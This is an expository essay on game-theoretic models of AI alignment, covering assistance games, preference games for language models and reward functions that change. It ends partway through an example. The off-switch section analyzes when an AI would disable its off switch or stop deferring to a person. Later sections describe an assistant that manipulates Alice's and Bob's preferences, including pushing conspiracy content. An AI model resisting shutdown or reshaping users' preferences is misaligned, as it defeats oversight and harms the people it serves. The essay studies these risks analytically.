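# Changing preferences and changing rules in game-theoretic models of AI alignment

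## What a game-theoretic model of alignment takes as given

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with what people intend and the norms they live by. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. It applies to alignment because an AI system rarely acts alone. A person instructs it, a developer trains it, other people's systems bargain or compete with it, and any of these may adjust to the rest. A game-theoretic model of alignment reduces such a situation to a few mathematical objects, which researchers use to look for a state in which the AI does what people want and no party can gain by changing only its own behavior.

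*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and groups its difficulties under three challenges: people's preferences differ, the aims of training can conflict, and values and circumstances change over time. Most of the models fix the players' preferences and the rules of the game in advance. This is harmless in chess, because a chess program cannot rewrite the rules or make its opponent want to lose. But an assistant that talks with someone every day may well change what that person wants, and an agent that writes and runs software can change what the parties are able to do.

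### Games, strategies and equilibria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions open to each player, and a utility function for each player. The utility function gives every possible outcome a number, called the payoff, which is higher for outcomes the player prefers. A strategy is a player's full plan of action. If all players move once, at the same time, a strategy is just the choice of an action, or a plan to choose at random with certain probabilities.

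The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and so does Column, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player has to know only their own payoffs to reason this way. The players don't have to be selfish either, because the payoffs can represent any goals. Two charities with rival projects can face the same dilemma as two thieves.

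A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this table, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection goes from 3 to 5. An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily good. Proving that some aligned behaviour is an equilibrium also doesn't show that the players will reach it, because many games have several equilibria. Suppose Ann chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right, and both get 1 for up-left or down-right and 0 otherwise. Up-left and down-right are both equilibria with the same payoffs, so the payoffs alone don't determine which one the players will reach.

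Letting one player go first can remove that difficulty. In a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game, the leader commits to a strategy, the follower sees it and makes the best reply, and the leader chooses with that reply in mind. The resulting pair of strategies is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If Ann leads and plays up, Bob plays left, which settles the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving first doesn't help, because the follower defects after either move and the leader can only choose between payoffs of 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues note that when the follower has several equally good replies, the modeller must also assume which one the leader should expect.

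### What the modeller fixes before play

A feature of a model is exogenous if the modeller fixes it from outside, and endogenous if what happens inside the model produces or changes it. In a textbook game, only the strategies are endogenous. The players, their available actions, their information, their payoffs and the rules (the order of moves and the way outcomes follow from actions) are exogenous. These exogenous features, apart from the payoffs, make up the game structure.

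In the 1960s, John Harsanyi showed how to model a player who is unsure of another's payoffs by giving the player probabilities over them. In his model, the true payoffs stay fixed while the player learns about them. A method for learning fixed payoffs can fail when the payoffs change, especially when the learner causes the change.

Each exogenous item could plausibly become endogenous once AI systems take part. Many of the examples below come from *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for economists.

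A game-theoretic model of alignment takes the number of players as given, but software can copy itself, so that number may depend on how the game is played. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers cannot perfectly tell sound machines from mutants that multiply faster, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium, and human consumption falls to zero.

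New actions can appear as well. Haupt and colleagues let learning programs write formal contracts with one another, and the programs cooperated more. To see why a contract can have this effect, suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma above sign one that makes anyone who defects pay the other 3. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 2 instead of 5, and cooperating against a defector brings 3 instead of 0. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does.

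What the players know about each other can change even more sharply when they are programs, because programs can read each other's source code. In a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz, each player submits a program that sees the other's source code before it moves. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Each player then earns 3, while a player who submitted any other program would face defection and earn at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played only once, which it could not be for people who cannot inspect each other's minds.

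The payoffs of both humans and AI systems can change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems help form what people want. They give the example of a weekend of YouTube recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but decades of experiments support the psychology they draw on, in which people partly construct their preferences as they choose. Hadfield and Koh consider an AI agent that replaces its own preferences because a future self with different preferences will better serve its present goal. For example, a negotiator who truly does not mind walking away may get a better price than one who only pretends.

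It is unclear whether today's AI systems have payoffs in the textbook sense. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose as if they maximised expected utility, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell dispute that such models have stable preferences. Hila (2026) objects more generally, in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, that classical game theory gives every player the same psychology of beliefs and desires, and that this assumption does not carry over to people dealing with AI. The payoffs a modeller assigns to an AI are therefore a hypothesis about it.

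Finally, the rules often depend on institutions that someone has to maintain. Traders who may never meet again can still stay honest if future partners can look up their past conduct. AI agents might erase or falsify such records. Harry Pei, whose work Hadfield and Koh summarise, finds that when players can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but sometimes survives among players who stay for a moderate length of time.

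### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a shopping assistant's records show that customers accept its suggestions more often than they did a year ago. At least four different things could explain this.

The customers may want different things from before, which is a change of preference. They may want the same things but have learned that the assistant's suggestions are good, which is a change of belief. The company may have made refusing a suggestion take three taps instead of one, which changes the customers' behaviour but not their preferences or beliefs. Or the customers who disliked the suggestions may have left, which changes the mix of preference types in the population without changing any individual.

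Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, use an example of two lottery tickets to separate preference from belief. Someone is indifferent between the tickets, then learns that the left-hand one is the winner and strongly prefers it. This person wanted a winning ticket all along. Their preference for the left-hand ticket is a derived preference, meaning one that rests on another preference and a piece of information. A fundamental preference rests on no other preference. When alignment researchers worry that an AI will change what people want, changes to fundamental preferences are the harder cases, because correcting a false belief will not undo them.

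A change in the rules can reverse a player's behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player defects. Now suppose that each round has a one-half chance of being followed by another, and that the opponent cooperates until the player first defects, then defects forever. The expected number of rounds is two, so steady cooperation yields an expected 3 + 3 = 6. Defecting at once yields 5 in the first round and an expected 1 from later rounds, also 6. If the chance of continuing is any higher, cooperation yields more. An observer who saw the player defect under the first rules and cooperate under the second might wrongly conclude that the player's preferences had changed.

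With the same payoffs, a population can shift even if no individual changes strategy. If half the players always cooperate, half always defect and they meet at random, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3. If higher earners leave more imitators or copies, cooperation will decline. This is the idea behind the equations that biologists call replicator dynamics.

Economists have argued for decades over how much preferences really change. George Stigler and Gary Becker claimed in 1977 that stable preferences could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing, if one looked closely at prices and incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences reports that economists then largely dropped the subject, and gives reasons to think they were hasty: behaviour varies with blood sugar and hormones, people remember having liked other things, and self-restraint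 hardly makes sense unless preferences can change. These are good reasons to think that fundamental preferences sometimes change, but they help little with the shopping assistant, where all four explanations remain open until someone collects data that can distinguish them.

Part of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. Many economists use it as shorthand for a pattern of choice. Under that definition, it makes no sense to ask whether a hidden preference stayed constant while the pattern changed under the same conditions. Strohmaier and Messerli instead take preferences to be mental states that cause choices, and talk of manipulated or corrupted preferences requires this meaning. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in a paper also called *Preference Change*, observe that most models of rational action list every possible state and action beforehand and let preferences change only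 when beliefs do. But someone who discovers an option they had never imagined may form a new preference without revising any belief in the model.

### Preferences about the other player

A relational preference is one that depends on who the other player is, or on what that player wants, intends or does. For example, a man finds at the end of a dinner that he has left his wallet at home, and his friend gladly pays for both. Another man forgets his wallet every time, and the same friend would rather not pay for him, even though he would be paying the same amount, because he thinks this man is doing something different.

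If Row is generous and cares about Column's income, a modeller can simply raise Row's payoff wherever Column does well. Intentions are harder to model because a standard utility function assigns one number to each combination of actions. "He brings no wallet, she pays" gets the same number whether he is honest or scheming. To capture the difference, the modeller has to include the honest and scheming men as separate types and specify her beliefs about which one she is facing.

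An AI built to help a person has a relational preference by design, because its success depends on what the person wants. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that AI is expected to pursue human goals while humans take no account of the AI's. Its case for mutual concern assumes that advanced AI will have goals of its own that are worth taking into account. A modeller can explore what follows from that assumption but cannot establish that it is true.

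### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem shows what follows from its assumptions. If the game has the payoffs in the table and is played only once, defection is the better choice, and no observation could disprove that. The proof does not show whether any real encounter between a person and an AI has those payoffs.

A simulation tests whether a proven result still holds for agents less idealized than those in the proof. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) uses both methods to study AI agents that farm barley or hops, trade, and decide what share of their output to send to humans and what share to spend on expanding the farm. The mathematical version gives every farm a yield of 1 and represents each agent's constitution, the document that guides it, as a few numbers for social preferences. In the simulation, the agents have written constitutions and revise them to become more productive.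 They can also store notes about seeds in these documents, so farming advice may crowd out the long-term goals. This can't happen in the mathematical version because yields are fixed. Even so, a simulation covers only the agents and settings its builders chose.

An experiment can test whether people or AI models behave as a theory assumes only if the game in the laboratory is the game in the theory. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The pair did not settle into constant defection, which Flood and Dresher saw as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash replied that the result did not show defection to be irrational in a single round, and that nobody could expect human players to reason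 backwards through a hundred moves.

Field records can show whether something happens in ordinary use, with real money at stake, but they seldom show why. In simulated markets, independent pricing programs can learn to hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Hadfield and Koh also point to evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Abada and Lambin suggest that programs may keep prices high because they explore too few alternatives while learning, and that forcing them to explore more pushes prices back down. High petrol prices look the same whether the programs have learned to punish a rival's price cuts or have never properly tried a low price.

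## Equilibrium models with fixed preferences and fixed rules

Researchers have proved the most about alignment in games whose payoffs and rules never change. The meaning of "aligned" depends on the game. In an assistance game, an AI is aligned if it maximizes a reward that only the person can see. In a preference game, a language model is aligned if people would not choose any rival's answers over its own more than half the time. In a newer kind of game, many language models choose which groups of people to represent, and the worry is that some group will end up unrepresented.

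### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the assistance game as a formal definition of the alignment problem. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. The paper criticizes that method because a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would want coffee for itself, when it should bring coffee to the person. The method also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, although people who want help usually explain and demonstrate.

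An assistance game begins with a random draw of the state of the world and a parameter, θ, that fixes the person's reward function. The person sees θ and the AI does not, but both know how likely each value was to be drawn. In every round both see the state, each chooses an action, both receive the same reward, and the state changes. The aligned solution is the pair of policies, or strategies, with the highest expected total reward. Since the AI has no separate goal, only missing information stops it from serving the person perfectly.

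In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the AI makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignored the AI, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The AI would infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1, but the AI can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the AI's. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach and the AI a reason to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed in.

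Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. The AI can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes the problem far easier than a general game with hidden information, though it can still be very hard. The best pair of policies is what the person and the AI could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ. Real people have no such agreement with their software, so someone who made one of each because she ran out of wire would mislead the AI about θ.

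### The off-switch game

A robot that is supposed to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it places no value on survival. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small assistance game to find out when an AI would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

The AI moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the AI off. The person knows what the action is worth to her. Suppose the AI believes the action is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4.

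| The AI's move | If the action is worth 1 | If it is worth −2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act at once** | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defer to the person** | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Deferring is best because the person allows the action only when it is good. The incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative, which here is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this incentive is never negative if the person chooses rationally. It is positive whenever the AI assigns some probability to both a good result and a bad one. This works only if the switch carries information, so the AI gains nothing by waiting if lightning rather than a person might turn it off.

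Deference in this game therefore depends on the AI being uncertain, the person being sufficiently rational and one payoff staying the same, and each of these conditions can fail.

An AI's uncertainty tends to shrink as it learns. If it comes to believe that the action is worth 1 with probability 0.99, acting is worth 0.97 and deferring 0.99, so it gains only 0.02 by deferring. This is harmless if the AI is right, but if the designers left the person's real payoff out of the possibilities it considers, it can become confident and wrong. Making the AI doubt everything doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that an AI produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty loses more value when the AI has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the person's decision is the AI's only source of information in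 their game. An AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

The person can also make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model someone who makes more of them when less is at stake. With a moderate amount of this noise (their parameter β set to 1), she would allow the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring would be worth 0.34 in the example above. If she instead gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 − 1.4e, which is better than switching off as long as she errs less than 43% of the time. The AI that is 99% sure stops deferring once she errs more than about 2% of the time. Sometimes an AI should not defer. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The difficulty is that the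 AI relies on its own estimates to determine whose judgment is too unreliable to defer to.

In an assistance game, the payoff parameter θ is defined as "static". *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the same assumption explicit by using Harsanyi's method for games with unknown payoffs, in which Nature draws the value of the action once, before anyone moves. Suppose the AI has watched someone approve an action for months and is 99% sure that she still wants it, but she has changed her mind and reaches for the off switch. The model doesn't allow her preference to change, so the AI can only conclude that she is making a mistake or that it misjudged her from the start. The more it has learned about her old preference, the more it will favour the first explanation. DR-MDPs drop this assumption and allow a person's reward function to change.

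In the two-player game, the AI works for one person and the only payoff is hers, so she never has a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) extends the game to several people who want different things. It finds that an impossibility theorem from social choice theory carries over, so people may gain by misrepresenting what they want.

### Preference games for language models

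Developers of language models usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, rather than trying to infer a whole reward function from behaviour. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to score each answer, and the developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The scores usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))], where r is the score. Because each answer has a single score, the model can't describe a cycle. If it predicts that A beats B and B beats C, it must also predict that A beats C.

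Cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes both answers and predicts how often people would prefer one to the other. They then set up a game between two policies. Here a policy is a language model's rule for answering, meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer. Policy π₁ tries to maximise the following quantity and policy π₂ tries to minimise it:

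J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − τ·KL(π₁, μ) + τ·KL(π₂, μ)

P is the share of comparisons that π₁ wins. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy departs from a reference model μ, usually the model before this stage of training. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under μ. The number τ sets how heavily the game penalises departure. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) justifies the penalty on the practical grounds that a preference model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and that the people who supplied the comparisons may be unrepresentative or make mistakes.

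Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Both players use the same policy in it, π*, which researchers take to be the aligned model. The equilibrium is a saddle point, meaning that for any other policy π,

J(π, π*) ≤ J(π*, π*) ≤ J(π*, π).

No rival does better against π* than π* does against itself, and π* does at least as well against any rival as against itself. Without the penalty, a policy playing itself wins half the time, so π* wins at least half its comparisons against every rival. Cai and colleagues describe alignment in this sense as non-domination, meaning that no other policy can systematically beat π*, though π* doesn't maximise anybody's hidden utility.

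The KL penalty weakens this guarantee. Suppose there are only two answers and people prefer A to B two times in three. Without a penalty, the equilibrium is to answer A every time. With τ = 1/6 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the equilibrium gives A 73% of the time. If the reference model gives A only 1% of the time, the equilibrium raises this to just under 3%, and a rival that always answered A would win about two comparisons in three. The equilibrium policy still has the better regularised payoff, since the rival incurs a large penalty for moving so far from the reference model. The developer therefore gets a compromise between people's preferences and the reference model's behaviour. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this solution with the quantal response equilibrium, an existing concept in economics in which players choose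 better options more often but not always.

### Cycles, and a sudden jump

The table shows how often each row's answer beats each column's answer in the three-way cycle. An answer compared with itself scores one half.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If a model always answers A, a rival that always answers C beats it two times in three. If the model instead gives each answer a third of the time, any rival beats it only half the time. This equal mix is the equilibrium without a KL penalty.

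Researchers measure how far a policy is from equilibrium by its duality gap, which is the highest payoff any rival could get as the first player against the policy, minus the lowest payoff the policy could get against any rival. Always answering A has a gap of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the equal mix has a gap of zero. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a closely related measure, how far a rival can push the policy's payoff below one half, which is 1/6 for always answering A. A small gap means that no rival can exploit the policy by much under the preference model used in training, but that model may not match what people prefer.

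Now suppose that the third of people who ranked the answers C, A, B come to like A slightly more than C. A then beats C two times in three. The other comparisons stay the same, so A now beats both alternatives, and the equilibrium jumps from an equal mix to A alone. The third of people who rank A last used to hear their favourite answer a third of the time, and now they never hear it.

The jump is even sharper if the change happens gradually. As C's win rate against A falls from two thirds towards one half, the equilibrium moves smoothly. At 51% it gives A and C about 48.5% each and B about 3%, but at 49% it gives A 100%. So if two people in a hundred change their minds, the model can go from giving answer C about half the time to never giving it.

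This qualifies a claim by Munos and colleagues. They say the equilibrium is less sensitive than RLHF to the mix of people, because it varies smoothly where the RLHF solution switches abruptly from one answer to another. This is true of their example, which also has three answers in a cycle, but the population changes they consider never break that cycle. When a change does break it, the equilibrium jumps too. A KL penalty makes the jump continuous, but the change gets steeper as the penalty gets smaller.

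### Can training find the equilibrium?

In many methods for finding an equilibrium, the average of all past policies converges but the latest policy may keep cycling. Storing dozens of old language models to average them takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues therefore designed Nash-MD, which trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference model. They proved that the latest policy converges and that its KL distance from equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates, and halving τ quadruples that number. The proof applies to a policy stored as a table with one entry per answer, not to a neural network.

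Munos and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on text summarisation, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. A policy trained only to beat the starting model did so in 94% of comparisons but won 15% against an RLHF model. The best Nash-MD version beat the starting model 98% of the time and the RLHF model 60% of the time. This is useful evidence that beating one fixed opponent is a poor test, but weak evidence that Nash-MD is better than RLHF, as the researchers acknowledge. The two methods learned from different models of preference, and nobody tuned the settings closely. The comparisons also relied on a language model's judgments rather than people's.

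It is harder to find an equilibrium when the comparison table has to be learned during training. According to Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, most analyses assume that the game is "fixed and known" and study only how quickly an algorithm finds its equilibrium. In practice, a developer learns about an answer only if some policy produces it and someone compares it with another. Nan and colleagues constructed a case in which a standard iterative method hardly ever produces the informative answers, so the number of samples it needs grows exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks. With a penalty weight of 0.01, their formula implies that even after 900 million samples the method would remain well short of equilibrium with 95% probability. They built this worst case for a proof, and it does not predict how ordinary training will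 go. They propose deliberately searching for rival policies that expose poorly explored parts of the game, which removes the exponential growth in theory. A practical version also beat the other methods they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model.

### What a preference game cannot represent

An answer that beats every other answer in pairwise comparison is called a Condorcet winner. If there isn't one, a natural fallback is the Smith set, the smallest set of answers that all beat every answer outside it. In the three-way cycle, the Smith set contains all three answers. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if the payoff were a function of the win rate instead of the win rate itself.

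They found that the game always selects a Condorcet winner, where one exists, if and only if the payoff for winning a majority is at least as high as for a tie and the payoff for losing is lower than for a tie. To guarantee that the game selects only from the Smith set, a continuous payoff must also be balanced, so that a win by a given margin raises the payoff above that of a tie by as much as a loss by the same margin lowers it. Ordinary win rates satisfy both conditions. Because the first condition depends only on which response wins each majority, a preference model can get every percentage wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner if it gets each majority right. But near 50%, a small error is enough to reverse a majority.

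The same disregard for margins can leave minorities unrepresented. If 75% of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is A every time, as it would be if 51% preferred A. Someone who wanted the model to reflect the population might want A three times in four. Shi and colleagues call this preference matching and prove that no smooth payoff learned from pairwise comparisons can guarantee a unique equilibrium that achieves it. This holds even if people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so it doesn't depend on cycles. In the three-way cycle, the game produces an equal mix only because any less even mix could be beaten, though the result can look like fairness to three groups. When one answer has a majority against every other, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is that answer alone.

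### Models that choose whom to serve

In a preference game, the developer combines everyone's comparisons before play begins. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets language models choose whose opinions to express. In its scenario, several models run social media accounts and compete for attention. Computing equilibria over every possible text is infeasible, so each model's action is a list of weights, one per human group, that add up to one. A model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 answers as the first group would 70% of the time and as the second group would 30% of the time.

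Each model gains from serving large groups, loses from drawing on groups that disagree, and loses when its weights resemble other models' weights, since similar accounts divide the same attention. Three coefficients, β_A for audience, β_I for inconsistency and β_D for diversity, set the importance of these terms. Wang and colleagues think of them as things a platform could adjust through its ranking rules. They proved that if an equilibrium gives every group some weight, then it is the only one of that kind, and all M models use the same weights:

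w* = (2β_I·C + (M − 1)β_D·I)⁻¹ (β_A·a − λ*·1)

Here a lists the groups' shares of the population, C is a matrix of how much the groups disagree, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a list of ones, and λ* is the number that makes the weights add up to one.

In an example with two groups, of 70% and 30%, the inconsistency penalty drops out because with only two groups it is the same for every mix. If there are two models and audience and diversity matter equally, both models use weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If audience matters twice as much, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. If it matters three times as much, the formula gives impossible weights of 1.1 and −0.1, so both models serve only the majority. More competition helps the smaller group. With five models and the original coefficients, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45.

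Wang and colleagues filled in the disagreement matrix for real groups using language models trained on text or answers from six political groups, five world regions or people with five personality traits. They then computed the equilibrium for a wide range of coefficients and counted a group as excluded if its weight fell below 0.05. Groups were excluded across large, connected regions of coefficient values. In one case, neuroticism was the most common trait but still lost nearly all its weight when the inconsistency penalty was high, because people with that trait answered least like everyone else. In another case, raising the diversity coefficient from 0 to 1 removed most of the exclusion.

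Part of the result about neuroticism comes from how the penalty is defined. A model that represents only one group can't be inconsistent, but the formula still penalizes it for all of that group's disagreements with the others. The formula therefore penalizes groups for being unusual, in addition to penalizing inconsistent mixtures.

The finding that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make exclusion worse also needs care. With a 4-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found exclusion in 4.5% of settings for the reasoning version and 0.5% for the ordinary one. But they counted only equilibria that give every group some weight. Their figures imply that no such equilibrium exists in about 55% of settings for the ordinary model and about 10% for the reasoning model. Any equilibrium in those settings has at least one model giving some group no weight,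 so counting those equilibria could reverse the ranking. The comparison between 7-billion-parameter models is sounder because the share of settings left out is similar. The rates there were 3.7% for the reasoning model and 0.2% for the ordinary ones.

Equilibria with zero weights are not always bad. The two-group example with equal coefficients has another equilibrium in which one model serves only the majority and the other serves only the minority, so both groups are represented. In these experiments, an equation, not the language models themselves, determined each model's audience, using payoffs that Wang and colleagues had assumed.

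### The cost of reaching agreement

Agents can take too long to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how much agents must communicate to become aligned when none of them is trying to cheat. N agents, some human and some artificial, have M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in and take turns sending messages. They are aligned when, for every objective, their expected values differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

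Nayebi proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power can reach this point within a number of messages proportional to

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of states in the largest task. D is the main problem. A task described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128. A formula of this kind gives only an upper limit, and a cleverer procedure might do better, but Nayebi also proves a lower limit. In some cases any procedure must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, so the cost has to grow with the number of objectives and with the square of the number of agents. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, his procedures take exponentially longer.

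Much of the communication is needed because the agents start with different beliefs. Scott Aaronson had shown that two agents with the same starting beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are, or about a thousand if ε and δ are both 0.1. Nayebi notes that assistance games implicitly assume shared starting beliefs, so they may understate how much communication an AI needs to learn from a person. His limits are for the worst case, though, and he identifies conditions under which agreement is more feasible. A person and an AI can also agree on the same mistaken estimate.

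### Where the guarantees hold

Cai and colleagues conclude from their survey that research on learning from preferences has stronger formal guarantees than most work on social interaction, simulation and long-term change. The strongest results concern two-player games with a known preference model, where researchers can prove that a unique equilibrium exists and that certain algorithms reach it. Guarantees are weaker where one model attacks and another defends, as in training against malicious prompts. These methods expose weaknesses that ordinary training misses, but they need a lot of computing power, are sensitive to the details of training, and rest on assumptions that seldom hold for systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Guarantees are weaker still for simulated societies of AI agents, because these can produce rich behaviour without revealing what causes it.

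Even the strongest of these guarantees requires the payoffs or the comparison table to stay fixed during the game. In an assistance game, chance draws θ once. In Wang and colleagues' game, the sizes of the groups and their disagreements don't respond to what the models post. Wang and colleagues suggest letting incentives and populations change together as the next step. Nayebi's agents exchange messages about objectives that the messages can't alter. Munos and colleagues favor preference models partly because a developer can keep one between rounds of training and add new comparisons to it, whereas a reward model has to be trained again. That works only if the people who made the old comparisons would still make them the same way after months of using the model.

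## Models in which an AI can change what a person wants

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues let the AI change the person's reward function, which an assistance game holds fixed. They begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food, so the assistant cannot follow both instructions.

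The choice is harder if the assistant helped to change Alice's mind. Suppose its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up content, but with habits that would have horrified her at the start.

### A reward function that can change

The standard model of an AI that acts step by step is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has a whole family of reward functions:

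M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A the set of the AI's actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in. Each θ in Θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores the step from state s to state s′ by action a. The transition rule T gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state together:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

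The AI's action a_t appears in this rule, so a single action can change both the world and how the person judges it.

The term "cognitive state" is deliberately broad. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given time as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her then. Such methods capture beliefs, moods and hunger as well as preferences, so a person's reward function in a DR-MDP may change when she has only learned a fact.

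A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, the AI can follow it without anyone having to choose among the person's different preferences. If there is no such policy, the problem has normative ambiguity, and the designer must pick a utility function U that scores whole histories. The choice of U determines which of those preferences the AI will serve.

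### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing at each step (say, each day). Showing him the content puts him in the "influenced" state, and a day without it returns him to his "natural" state. His two reward functions score the AI's actions as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural Bob's score** | 10 | −100 |
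| **Influenced Bob's score** | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this content, even on days when he would be a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it. No policy is optimal for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

One natural choice of U is real-time reward, in which the Bob who lives through each day scores that day. Over H days, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing the content every day loses 100 on the first day, when natural Bob is the judge, and earns 100 on each later day, for a total of 100(H − 2). With a horizon of two days, the AI does better by leaving him alone, by 20 to 0. With three days it does better by influencing him, by 100 to 30, and with ten days by 800 to 100. At any horizon above 2, the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. (A table in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which can't be right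 for real-time reward, since a one-day plan would lose 100.)

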